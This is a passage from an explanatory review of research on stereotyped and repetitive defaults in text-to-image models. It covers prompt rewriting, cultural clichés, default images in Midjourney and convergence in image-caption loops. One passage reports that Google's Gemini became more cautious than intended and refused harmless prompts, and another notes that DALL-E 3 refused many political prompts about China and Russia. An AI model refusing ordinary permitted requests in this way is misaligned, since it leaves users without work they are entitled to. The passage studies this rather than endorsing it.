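|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | −0.8 | +2.9 | +8.6 |
| Steering with the two attributes alone | not tested | +1.8 | +7.9 |
| Steering with the stereotype and anti-stereotype prompts | not tested | +0.5 | +9.5 |

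Without a unit to identify the problem, the rewriter changed the mover to "a professional mover" in work attire, which didn't address gender. When given the correct unit, it added "regardless of gender".

The search found the correct unit for only 40 percent of the prompts. When Dai and colleagues removed the correct unit from the collection, as if nobody had recorded that stereotype, none of the methods beat the unmodified model. For a long-serving army commander, the relevant contrast was between intimidating and kind, but the search returned one between smart and scruffy clothes. Units about similar people often concern a different stereotype, and correcting that one changes the picture but leaves the relevant stereotype in place.

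The best results are modest. Steering with the correct pair of prompts raised the average to 36.9, but the share of pictures that matched the neutral prompt fell from 87.5 to 67.5 percent. Rewriting with the correct unit kept that share at 80.4 percent. Because Qwen3-VL both wrote the new prompts and scored the pictures, Dai and colleagues rescored a subset with InternVL3. The new scores confirmed that the pictures became less stereotypical but showed no significant gain in the combined score.

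### Objects and behaviour

Defaults also affect pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five models for pictures of eight kinds of product, including cars, laptops, sofas and teddy bears. Each product had one plain prompt, such as "car, one product only, no people", and nine that named a group, such as "car for women". Each model made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. A vision-language model recorded eight attributes of each picture, such as colour, body type and background.

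Choi and colleagues examined defaults in the strict sense by comparing the plain pictures with those for each group, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of attributes) to 1 (nothing in common). On average, the plain pictures were closest to products for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), and furthest from products for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). The differences are small, but the ranking is fairly consistent, although for Qwen-Image the closest group was men.

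Naming a group had a larger effect. Cars for men were mostly sedans, while cars for women were compacts or hatchbacks. Flux.2 Pro drew rose gold laptops for women, and GPT Image-1 drew chocolate brown teddy bears for Black people. When prompted for a "cup for women", Imagen 4 and Flux.2 Pro drew a menstrual cup.

In 852 cases (26.6 percent), all 20 pictures had the same value for an attribute. The percentage implies about 3,200 cases, which is the number of models, objects, prompts and attributes multiplied together, so each case is a single attribute and not a whole design. One attribute is whether there is text in the background, so some of the uniform results are probably harmless. The prompt "car for women" also asks for something different from a plain car, and a model that drew the same car for everybody would be ignoring part of the prompt. The stronger objection is to a model drawing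 only one kind of car for women.

In a test of three models on cars and sofas, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the difference between designs for different groups by an average of 31 percent. In Flux.2 Pro, the designs within each group also became slightly more varied. In GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image they became more uniform, and GPT Image-1's cars for men and women converged on nearly the same design. The instruction rules something out but gives the model no alternative, so the model may move to another default.

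Low variety is easier to interpret when a model follows instructions. SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, seemed more varied than most models, but 56 percent of its pictures broke the rule against showing people or showed more than one product.

Models also have defaults for how people in a scene behave, which a search for stereotypes about groups would miss. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six systems prompts such as one for a teacher and students communicating in a classroom, which left open whether the teacher lectured from the front or leaned in to listen. All six systems tended towards equality over hierarchy, the individual over the group, and enjoyment over restraint. Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English did not reverse any of these tendencies, and setting the scene in China mostly changed their strength.

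### Whether newer models are less biased

In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They found that general-purpose (foundation) models were becoming less biased, while models adapted for art or animation were strongly biased and becoming more so.

Their idea of bias is different, though. They used a method from *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out to measure bias in general and not only social bias. Each model drew 100 random objects three times. The score combines how often the requested object is missing, how far the unrequested objects are concentrated on a few kinds, and how much the contents of the picture differ from the prompt. The last of these is

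1 − (objects both requested and shown) / (objects requested or shown)

If the prompt asks for an apple and the picture shows an apple on a tree, one object is in both the prompt and the picture and two are in at least one of them, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The tree counts as bias. Because the prompts name objects, the score gives almost no information about which people a model draws for an occupation, and it can improve even if the model still draws every mover as a man.

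The result for art models also follows from how bias is measured. Somebody who adapts a model to draw one character or style wants it to do so whatever the prompt, and Vice and colleagues accept that much of this bias is intentional. Designers still benefit from knowing that such a model will often add things nobody requested.

Measured social bias has not fallen steadily. Gupta and Brown calculated how far the images from each generation of Stable Diffusion were from an even gender split, averaged over 20 occupations. The distance was 28.9 percentage points in version 1.5, 31.5 in version 2.1, 32.5 in SDXL and 29.1 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The newest version drew more women as teachers and social workers than the others, but 98 percent of its pilots were men.

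*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order for two of these models. Its score covers sex, race and age, and is higher when the output is closer to population statistics. SDXL scored 89.3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 86.6. PixArt-Σ and Playground 2.5, which both came out after version 1.5, scored lower than either. Three versions of SDXL tuned for speed scored between 85.8 and 87.8, which somewhat supports the idea that such tuning strengthens defaults.

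Whether models are improving therefore depends on the attribute and the measure. None of these three comparisons includes a model from 2026. The IMPLICIT-Bench scores for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 show that recent systems still have strong stereotyped defaults, but they don't show whether those defaults have become rarer.

### How far to trust automatic judges

Nearly all of these numbers come from a program that looks at the pictures, and its accuracy depends on the attribute. Luo and colleagues compared several judges with ten trained people on 1,000 generated pictures:

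| Judge | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| InternVL, as released | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, further trained on labelled faces | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

Results on gender are therefore the most reliable, while older figures for race that rely on CLIP, including those of Bianchi and colleagues, need a wider margin of error. Results can also reflect the judge's own categories. When Luccioni and colleagues used a captioning program, about 98 percent of its captions contained a gendered word, and none described anyone as non-binary.

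Judging a stereotype is harder than judging a person's sex. In the human ratings for IMPLICIT-Bench, a picture of somebody driving a golf cart to help a resort guest averaged 4.25 out of 5 for stereotyping, because people noticed the race of the person serving. Qwen3-VL gave it 0. Both judges that had selected the scenes gave 4 to a picture of a woman in an office with hunting trophies, apparently because trophies seem masculine, while people gave it an average of 0.42. Over all the rated pictures, those two judges' scores correlated with the human averages at 0.76 and 0.78. InternVL3's scores correlated at only 0.46 and were about half as high as Qwen3-VL's. A difference between two models scored by the same judge is therefore more informative than either score alone.

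### What share would count as unbiased

Whether a share of women or Black people is too low depends on the benchmark. In *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), Black people made up 9 percent of the workers drawn by Midjourney, 5 percent by Stable Diffusion and 2 percent by DALL-E 2. All three shares are below the Black share of the United States workforce, which is 12.6 percent. But compared with pictures from Google Images, where the share was 5.4 percent, Midjourney showed more Black people than expected, Stable Diffusion showed about as many, and only DALL-E 2 showed too few.

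Workforce figures also have problems, because they describe one country and a prompt may not correspond to a single job. Gupta and Brown compared results for the prompt "cleaner" with a workforce that was 46 percent women, an average across janitors (about 29 percent) and housekeepers (about 89 percent). Luo and colleagues used United States workforce figures for occupations and world population figures for other prompts, and they call both practical substitutes, not targets for fairness.

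Comparing results with an even split is simpler, but it also means counting a reversal of the stereotype as bias. Hammad and Sowah found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, and their examples include an all-female set of data scientists. This may be because OpenAI was changing the prompts before they reached the model. The all-female set avoids the stereotype, but it is as far from an even split as an all-male set and gives a designer no more variety.

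A summary score can make large gaps look small. For each attribute, Luo and colleagues treat the generated shares and the reference shares as two lists of numbers and measure the angle between them:

score = 100 × (cosine of the angle + 1) / 2

If the reference is half men and half women, a model that draws only men still scores about 85 on gender. The model's list is (1, 0) and the reference list is (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine of about 0.71 between them gives that score.

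The same average can also result from different problems. A model may draw one group in every context, or different groups for high-status and low-status roles. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, had people label pictures from two models and found both patterns. Flux-1 drew mostly White people for both high-income and low-income jobs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew Latino people in 3 percent of pictures of high-income jobs and 32 percent of pictures of low-income ones. More varied results for every prompt would help with Flux-1's pattern, but fixing Stable Diffusion 1.5's would also require removing the link between ethnicity and income.

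Tests of explicit requests don't require choosing a baseline. If a designer asks for a woman mover and the model draws a man, the picture is wrong regardless of what share of movers are women.

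## How automatic prompt rewriting adds stereotypes

Prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt, can add many details to a short request. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for developers, gives the example "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The revised prompt adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. These are reasonable guesses, but the user asked for none of them. If the picture looks like a postcard, the cause may be the revised prompt rather than the image model.

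### Why companies rewrite prompts

OpenAI had a technical reason for rewriting prompts. According to *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, 95 percent of the captions used to train DALL-E 3 were machine-written, and most of those were long and detailed. A model trained on long captions works best with long prompts, but people tend to type short ones, so GPT-4 expands them. For example, GPT-4 added a sunlit field, tattered clothes and a straw hat to a prompt about a bird scaring a scarecrow.

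Rewriting also helps companies enforce their rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) mentions removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI used rewriting against defaults too. In early trials, DALL-E 3 drew mostly white, young and female people, so the company tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse ones. (The preference for women that Hammad and Sowah found in DALL-E 3 may therefore come from the image model and not from the rewriting.)

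OpenAI warned that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human attributes to things that weren't human. Passing the prompt through a second language model raised OpenAI's internal score for desired behaviour from 64.0 to as much as 77.1. The company released DALL-E 3 without this step, partly because of the delay.

People who use these systems through a website usually can't see the revised prompt or turn the rewriting off, as Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. Developers can read the prompts that OpenAI's chat model automatically revises, according to the company's *Image generation* guide, which covers the GPT Image 2.5 models. Developers using Imagen 4 can switch off rewriting, which is on by default, according to Google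 Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Google returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words.

Other companies have offered less control. Microsoft didn't let its customers disable rewriting for DALL-E 3, which it retired in March 2026. In an experiment described in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), researchers tried to suppress the rewriting with a hidden instruction to leave the user's prompt unchanged. xAI stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026, just before Urman and colleagues planned to collect them.

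### From "a lawyer in Finland" to a snowy street

Urman and colleagues gave GPT Image 1.5 the prompt "a lawyer in Finland", written in Finnish. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, rewrote this as a request for a "stylized illustration" of a lawyer in a dark suit and tie, holding a briefcase and a folder. The background in the rewritten prompt is a Nordic street with "snow-dusted buildings" and a subtle Finnish flag motif.

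The original prompt left open the season, the clothes, the setting and whether the picture was a photograph or a drawing. The revision specifies all four, so the image model can no longer produce a photograph of a lawyer in July without departing from the prompt. The model might have added snow by default, but snow is now part of the prompt, and a model that follows prompts closely will draw it more reliably. The revision doesn't specify the lawyer's gender, so the image model still has to choose one, although the tie suggests a man.

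### How revisions differ between countries

To see whether such additions form a pattern, Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", in 14 areas including housing, work, politics and religion. Each prompt appears once in English with no place named and once for each of 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as Italian and Italy, for a total of 8,960 prompts. The researchers collected revisions from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

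Their first score, contextual markedness, measures how much a revision changes when the prompt names a place. A sentence encoder turns each revised prompt into a vector, and the score is

1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

where e₀ is the vector for the revision without a place and e_c is the vector for the revision of the same prompt with a place. A score of 0 means that the encoder treats the two texts as equivalent. Urman and colleagues average the score over all the prompts for a place.

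The United States had the lowest average in every system (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were nearly as high. So when the user names no place, the revision is closest to what the rewriter would write for the United States.

A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a Finnish living room should differ from an unspecified one. Language may also explain part of the gap, since the American and British prompts were in English, as were the prompts that named no place. But language is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Germany had the next lowest score after the United Kingdom.

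The cultural flattening score measures whether the rewriter adds the same narrow vocabulary regardless of the subject. Urman and colleagues collect the words that revisions add for a place, leaving out place names. They weight each word so that it scores high if revisions add it often for this place but rarely for others. Then they calculate

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the distinct added words whose weight is in the top quarter of weights in that system. Spread is the share of prompts whose revision adds at least one of the place's ten highest-weighted words.

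Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three systems, whether the prompts were in German, French or Italian. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5 with Swedish prompts. For the Swiss and Nordic pairings, only 15 to 22 percent of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of revisions. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

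This ranking depends on how prevalence and spread are combined. Urman and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.55 to a place with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9, and 0.5 to a place with 0.5 for both. They chose it to penalise such imbalance, which it doesn't do, whereas the geometric mean would give 0.42 and 0.5, reversing the order. The spread is easier to interpret by itself. For example, most Finnish revisions contain something like snow, pine or birch, even when the subject is advertising or politics.

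These are the four highest-weighted words for five of the pairings:

| Place and language | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead |
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern | pine, nordic, snow, birch | nordic, snowy, winter, snow |
| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alps, chalet, snow, alpine | alps, alpine, mountain, snow |
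| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas | pyramid, palm, arab, desert |
| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial | picado, papel, talavera, mural |

(Koshary is a dish of rice, lentils and pasta, and feluccas are sailing boats. Papel picado is decorative cut paper, and Talavera is painted pottery.)

The method would produce a list like this for any place because it selects distinctive words, and the American list includes some clichés too. Urman and colleagues used their own judgment to decide which lists were stereotypical. The stereotypes are clearer in individual revisions. DALL-E 3 revised a prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt to describe a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to a prompt for an opposition politician in Australia.

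### Whether the rewriting changes the picture

An image model might draw snow or koalas even if the rewriter doesn't add them to the prompt. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's revisions of them to two open models with no rewriting layer, FLUX.2 and SDXL Lightning (a fast version of SDXL). They kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers calculated the flattening score from the descriptions. The prompts covered four countries and were all in English, because the language of a prompt can itself change the picture.

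| Flattening score | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, revised prompt | FLUX.2, original prompt | FLUX.2, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

An average of two shares can't exceed 1, so these scores are apparently sums of prevalence and spread. They aren't comparable with the earlier scores for revised prompts. The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the increase on SDXL and four fifths of it on FLUX.2, while the scores for the United States hardly changed.

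The effect on individual objects is easier to interpret. The word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in the descriptions of 12 percent of FLUX.2's British pictures with the original prompts and 40 percent with the revised ones. Mentions of rain rose from 0 to 9 percent, and mentions of desert in the Australian pictures rose from 0 to 14 percent. The image model and settings were the same, so the revised wording must have caused these changes.

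India is a partial exception. FLUX.2 already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, so some of the clichés came from the image model. The rewritten prompts added others, including marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. On SDXL, the increase in markedness for India was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of Indian pictures described as showing unpaved ground fell from 6.7 percent to zero after rewriting.

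The main test covers only four English-speaking contexts and one rewriter, which Urman and colleagues chose partly because it was cheap. A smaller follow-up on Switzerland compared prompts in German, French or Italian with English prompts and their rewritten versions. Rewriting added things like lederhosen and fondue, while changing the language mostly produced unrelated differences, such as billboards and stovetops. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to English-speaking countries, but Switzerland is only one more case.

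For the commercial systems themselves, the evidence is only correlational. Urman and colleagues checked how many of the 20 most distinctive words in descriptions of each system's pictures of a place were also among the 20 most distinctive words in the revised prompts. The average overlap was 46 percent for Imagen 4, 44 percent for DALL-E 3 and 33 percent for GPT Image 1.5. The image models may have added much of what the other words describe.

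### Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people

A correction meant to make pictures more diverse can also go wrong. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 22 February 2024). The pictures that caused an outcry included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo (2024).

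Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

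The episode shows that a company's own correction can override what a prompt implies. Raghavan attributes the inaccurate pictures to "tuning" and doesn't mention prompt rewriting, so the episode isn't evidence that rewriting caused them.

For the prompt "a family", Urman and colleagues recorded a DALL-E 3 revision with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. OpenAI intended to add such details only when the prompt left them open. It can be hard to decide when that is the case, because a prompt can settle an attribute without naming it. For example, "a Viking" doesn't mention skin tone, but it limits the choice in a historical illustration. Still, Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, found that rewriting made pictures more diverse and less biased, though it sometimes departed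 from what the user wanted.

Refusals can also vary by country. Even after repeated attempts, DALL-E 3 produced no picture for 72 percent of WORLDVIEW's political prompts about mainland China and 50 percent of those about Russia, compared with under 17 percent for English-speaking countries.

### Finding the stage responsible

A creator who keeps getting snow in pictures of Finland can first check the revised prompt, if the system provides it. If the revised prompt mentions snow, switching to another image model behind the same rewriter probably won't help. Otherwise, the snow more likely comes from the image model and its training data.

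Even when the revised prompt contains a cliché, the image model might have drawn it anyway, as FLUX.2 did with bindis and dhotis. To find out, the creator would need to compare pictures from the original prompt with rewriting on and off. Developers can do this with Imagen 4, although Google Cloud warns that turning rewriting off may reduce picture quality and how closely the picture matches the prompt.

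Using an open model avoids a company's hidden rewriter, but not a fixed instruction like the one in Qwen-Image. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* reproduces the instruction for SANA1.5, which is to write an "Enhanced prompt" with detailed visual descriptions. Specifying the season, setting and medium should leave a rewriter less to fill in, but Urman and colleagues didn't test detailed prompts.

In the Gemini case, Google was already applying its diversity correction where it didn't belong. If Google had blamed a stereotyped image model and tuned the feature harder for diversity, it could have produced more inaccurate historical pictures.

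## Repeated motifs in response to unusual prompts

Image models also repeat subjects, compositions and styles that have little to do with stereotypes about people or places. Simonen and colleagues give the example of "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers. Given this word as a prompt, Midjourney can produce one of its default images, a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

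### Ten pictures for 130 prompts

Simonen and colleagues wrote 130 short prompts that they expected to be rare in Midjourney's training data, and searched for each one in a tool that covers 5.8 billion captioned pictures. The prompts included invented names ("Shelan Creswell"), corrupted words ("Greagoft"), web addresses, abbreviations, and everyday words in Finnish and Tagalog. Some were glitch tokens, which are strings such as "rawdownload" that can make language models malfunction. Random strings of characters often produced default images too, but the researchers left them out because people who want a meaningful picture rarely type them.

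Midjourney 6.1 made four pictures for each prompt, 520 in total. Two of the researchers sorted these by eye and found ten motifs that recurred across unrelated prompts. They named one "Lady-Birdhead", a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The others often included human figures, birds, clouds, trees and flowers.

All the prompts used the same seed, the number that sets the starting noise. If the words have little effect, pictures that start from the same noise are likely to end up alike. With different seeds, the same prompt gave different default images, which shared some motifs but which a viewer might not connect. The ten pictures therefore depend partly on the seed, while the themes are more stable.

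Simonen and colleagues also varied the prompts in a few small tests. Adding "in the style of cubism" or "oil on canvas" to "kinkku" (Finnish for ham) changed the style but kept the motif. When given longer prompts, Midjourney drew what the familiar words described, and the default image disappeared. Prompts combining two trigger words still produced default images, but prompts containing all 20 trigger words from one group rarely did. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar results, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 produced more surreal pictures with related motifs, such as portraits entwined with plants or animals.

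### Default images in everyday use

Simonen and colleagues looked for default images outside the laboratory by downloading pictures from four public Midjourney channels on the chat service Discord. They removed duplicate prompts and those longer than 25 characters. This left 189,432 prompts from July 2022 to March 2025, each with four pictures, for a total of 757,728.

The researchers used CLIP to turn each picture into a vector and grouped pictures whose vectors were very close. Many groups obviously came from similar prompts, such as "dog" and "labrador". They therefore discarded any group in which one word appeared in at least half of the prompts, or whose prompts were too similar in meaning. The remaining 4,715 groups contained 36,243 pictures. Their motifs included a town on a floating island and a person climbing an endless staircase.

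Simonen and colleagues report that default images make up 4.84 percent of the dataset, although their counts give 4.78 percent. The dataset contains only short prompts, so neither figure can be applied to all Midjourney pictures. Many users write long prompts, in which familiar words usually determine the picture. The result also depends on the similarity thresholds, which the researchers chose by inspecting the output of more than 100 clustering runs.

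The method would count similar dreamlike scenes as default images even when they are reasonable responses to differently worded poetic prompts. It can also miss real default images, because different seeds produce different versions of them. None of the ten pictures from the first experiment turned up in the larger dataset, which Simonen and colleagues attribute to its mostly random seeds. They call the clusters candidates for that reason.

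### Whether people mind the mismatch

Simonen and colleagues then showed 48 people four pictures, each with a prompt, and asked how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the pictures, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with an invented word before generating the picture.

| Picture | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Woman with a raven on her head, with "raven" replaced | 4.9 |
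| Picture with "leaves and flowers" replaced | 2.6 |
| Picture made from the prompt as shown | 4.6 |
| Default image | 2.4 |

The picture generated without the word "raven" scored slightly higher than the one that used its full prompt. It looked almost as if a raven could be there, so most participants seem not to have noticed the mismatch. However, they rated only their satisfaction, and some may have noticed the difference and not minded. The comparison also used only one picture of each kind, and the participants hadn't written the prompts themselves, so a designer who wanted a raven for a reason might be less satisfied.

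The default image scored poorly because it plainly didn't match its prompt. A partial failure is harder to notice, because the familiar words can produce an attractive picture while the unusual word has almost no effect.

### How original wording leads to unoriginal pictures

A word narrows the range of likely pictures only if the model has learned to connect it with something visible. "Raven" makes a black bird much more likely, but a made-up word like "Greagoft" hardly changes the probabilities, so the model draws something common across its training pictures. An invented name for a creature and a misspelling of "tractor" may therefore produce the same portrait.

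This explanation fits the test results, but Simonen and colleagues could not confirm it because they had no access to Midjourney's model or training data. Midjourney may also rewrite prompts or adjust its sampling to make results more varied, and either step could affect default images. The researchers tested only Midjourney.

They end with eight postulates, some better supported than others. They observed that different versions have different default images, that style words change a default image without removing its motif, and that one prompt can produce several default images. They also postulate that creative prompts trigger default images more often and that newer models produce fewer of them. These two remain predictions because they did not score prompts for creativity or report how the frequency changed between versions.

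An unusual idea can be described in familiar words, as in a prompt for a portrait "made entirely of shifting sand." A creator who suspects that a word has no effect can test it by replacing it with an invented word and keeping the seed the same. If the picture hardly changes, describing the thing plainly will probably work better than naming it.

### Familiar words and repeated motifs

Models also repeat themselves when they depict a word correctly. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 150 abstract Chinese words, such as those for marriage and freedom, without suggesting any objects or scenes. Each model made three pictures per word, 2,700 in total. A vision-language model scored how well each picture expressed the word's meaning.

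The researchers measured variety by comparing the pictures directly and by comparing written descriptions of the visual metaphor in each one. A word counted as low in variety if both measures were below the median for the whole study.

| Model | Pictures that express the word | Words with low variety, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 90.4% | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 49 |
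| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 37 |

GPT Image 2 was the most accurate and least varied model. It repeatedly drew marriage as wedding rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight. Qwen-Image was more varied, but much of that variety is of little use because most of its pictures failed to express the prompted word. NextStep-1.1 often changed the style and composition while repeating the same metaphor, so a designer might mistake one idea for several.

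The count of 112 is relative to the other models, and three pictures per word is a small sample. The accuracy scores are also rough, since they correlated at only 0.36 with human ratings of 90 pictures. Still, the difference between GPT Image 2 and the others is large. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026), which covers 600 pictures from five systems, gives a weaker hint of the same pattern. The systems seemed to produce less varied pictures for prompts they handled accurately, such as "High Gothic", than for prompts they handled badly, such as "Carolingian".

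Each model also has its own look. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave four open models the same prompts for 1,000 kinds of object and trained a classifier to identify which model had made each picture. The classifier was right every time on prompts it had not seen in training. People choosing between two models were right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

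Texture alone was nearly enough for a classifier to identify the model that made an image. Written descriptions of the style or background, neither of which the prompts specified, were enough to identify the model about 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A designer who uses one model for everything will therefore get its tendencies in every project, including some that are hard to see. The test shows that the models differ consistently, but it doesn't measure how similar one model's images are to one another.

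### Repeated chairs

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, looked for repetition in office chairs designed with ChatGPT and Midjourney. They asked ten novice designers to create innovative chairs and compared the 96 submissions with 105 entries from the Red Dot design contest.

On average, the Midjourney chairs differed less from one another than the contest entries did. Measured with CLIP, the average distance between two chairs was about 15 percent smaller for shape, 17 percent for colour and 2 percent for texture. Only two of the 96 pictures showed a chair from the front. Many designs put a new surface on an ordinary chair, such as a puzzle pattern or Mondrian's blocks of colour. Eight of the ten designers said they had noticed repetition in Midjourney's output.

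Chen and colleagues call this "GenAI design fixation", but they measured repetition in the pictures, not fixation in the designers.

The contest entries are also a demanding comparison because they come from many designers and took far longer to develop than the 30 minutes the novices had. Nearly all the novices copied ChatGPT's descriptions or prompts straight into Midjourney, and only two edited the prompts it wrote. Some of the repetition may therefore come from ChatGPT, which kept suggesting "ergonomic" and "modular" chairs.

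### Loops between image and caption models

Repetition can build up when one model's output becomes another model's input. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes a loop between SDXL, an image model, and LLaVA, a vision-language model. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and SDXL used that description as its next prompt. *Mimesis and Machinic Agency* (Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata, 2024) explored similar loops the year before and cites earlier artworks, including a 2017 video installation by Jake Elwes.

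Hintze and colleagues started with 100 prompts that a search program had selected to be as different from each other as possible. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds at each of seven temperature settings, which control how randomly LLaVA chooses words, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

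The descriptions changed quickly at first. After about 20 rounds, the change from one description to the next settled at a steady level, which was higher at higher temperatures. The final pictures shared many motifs, such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and city streets at night. The researchers call them "visual elevator music".

A clustering program sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, and the groups included runs from every temperature. The number 12 is only a rough summary, because this type of program creates as many groups as its user specifies. The researchers chose 12 because adding more groups improved the fit only slightly. Some groups, such as sports and action scenes, are also broad. The shared motifs are therefore better evidence of convergence than the exact number of groups.

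Hintze and colleagues combined four image models with four captioning models and ran each pair from 40 starting prompts. The pictures again converged on generic motifs, so the result did not depend on one pair of models. The captioning model explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much descriptions changed between rounds, while the image model explained 0.2 percent. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that consecutive outputs in such a loop quickly become similar. This finding alone shows that each loop stabilizes, but different runs could still stabilize on different pictures.

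In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training pictures, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data. The instructions may also have contributed. The 50-word limit removed detail in every round, and asking LLaVA to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have favoured dramatic scenes such as storms. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, a stable motif sometimes changed to another generic one after several hundred.

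Few designers would let two models run for 100 rounds without intervening, so the experiment is more relevant to automated workflows and to people who ask a language model to describe a picture and then use the description as the next prompt.

### Users' formulaic prompts

Some of the sameness may come from people typing similar prompts. *Patterns of Creativity* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2024) compared 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord server in October 2022 with an equal number from the image-sharing site CivitAI, written between October 2023 and April 2024. Many prompts in both collections used the same stock phrases, such as "cinematic", "highly detailed" and "8k". Nearly 70 percent of the CivitAI prompts fell into the group with the least original combinations of topics.

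To study how prompts relate to the pictures they produce, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic scored the prompts for portraits in the Discord collection by how rare their words were. They then compared 975 portraits from high-scoring prompts with 975 from low-scoring ones. In CLIP's embedding space, portraits from high-scoring prompts were on average 6.75 from the centre of their group, compared with 5.42 for those from low-scoring prompts. Typical low-scoring prompts asked for a beautiful woman in soft light, while the high-scoring prompts included one for a shark holding a guitar.

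In the work on default images, rare words led to repeated pictures. That result probably differs from this one because "shark" and "guitar" are rare in portrait prompts but familiar to the model, while "Greagoft" is unfamiliar to it. Pictures vary more when people ask for different things that the model can draw.

The comparison can't measure how much of the sameness comes from users. A model that follows its prompts will draw more varied pictures for more varied requests, whatever its defaults are. The score also increases with prompt length, so the more original group may have contained more detailed prompts. Wang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues gave every model in their tests the same prompts, so users' habits can't explain why GPT Image 2 repeated its metaphors more than the others or why each model had its own look. Users' habits and the models' defaults both contribute, but nobody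 has measured how much each contributes in ordinary use.

Seeking likes may lead users to write formulaic prompts. In a statistical model of likes on CivitAI, feminine subjects, varied camera angles and fantasy elements were better predictors than the prompt's originality.

### Finding what the pictures share

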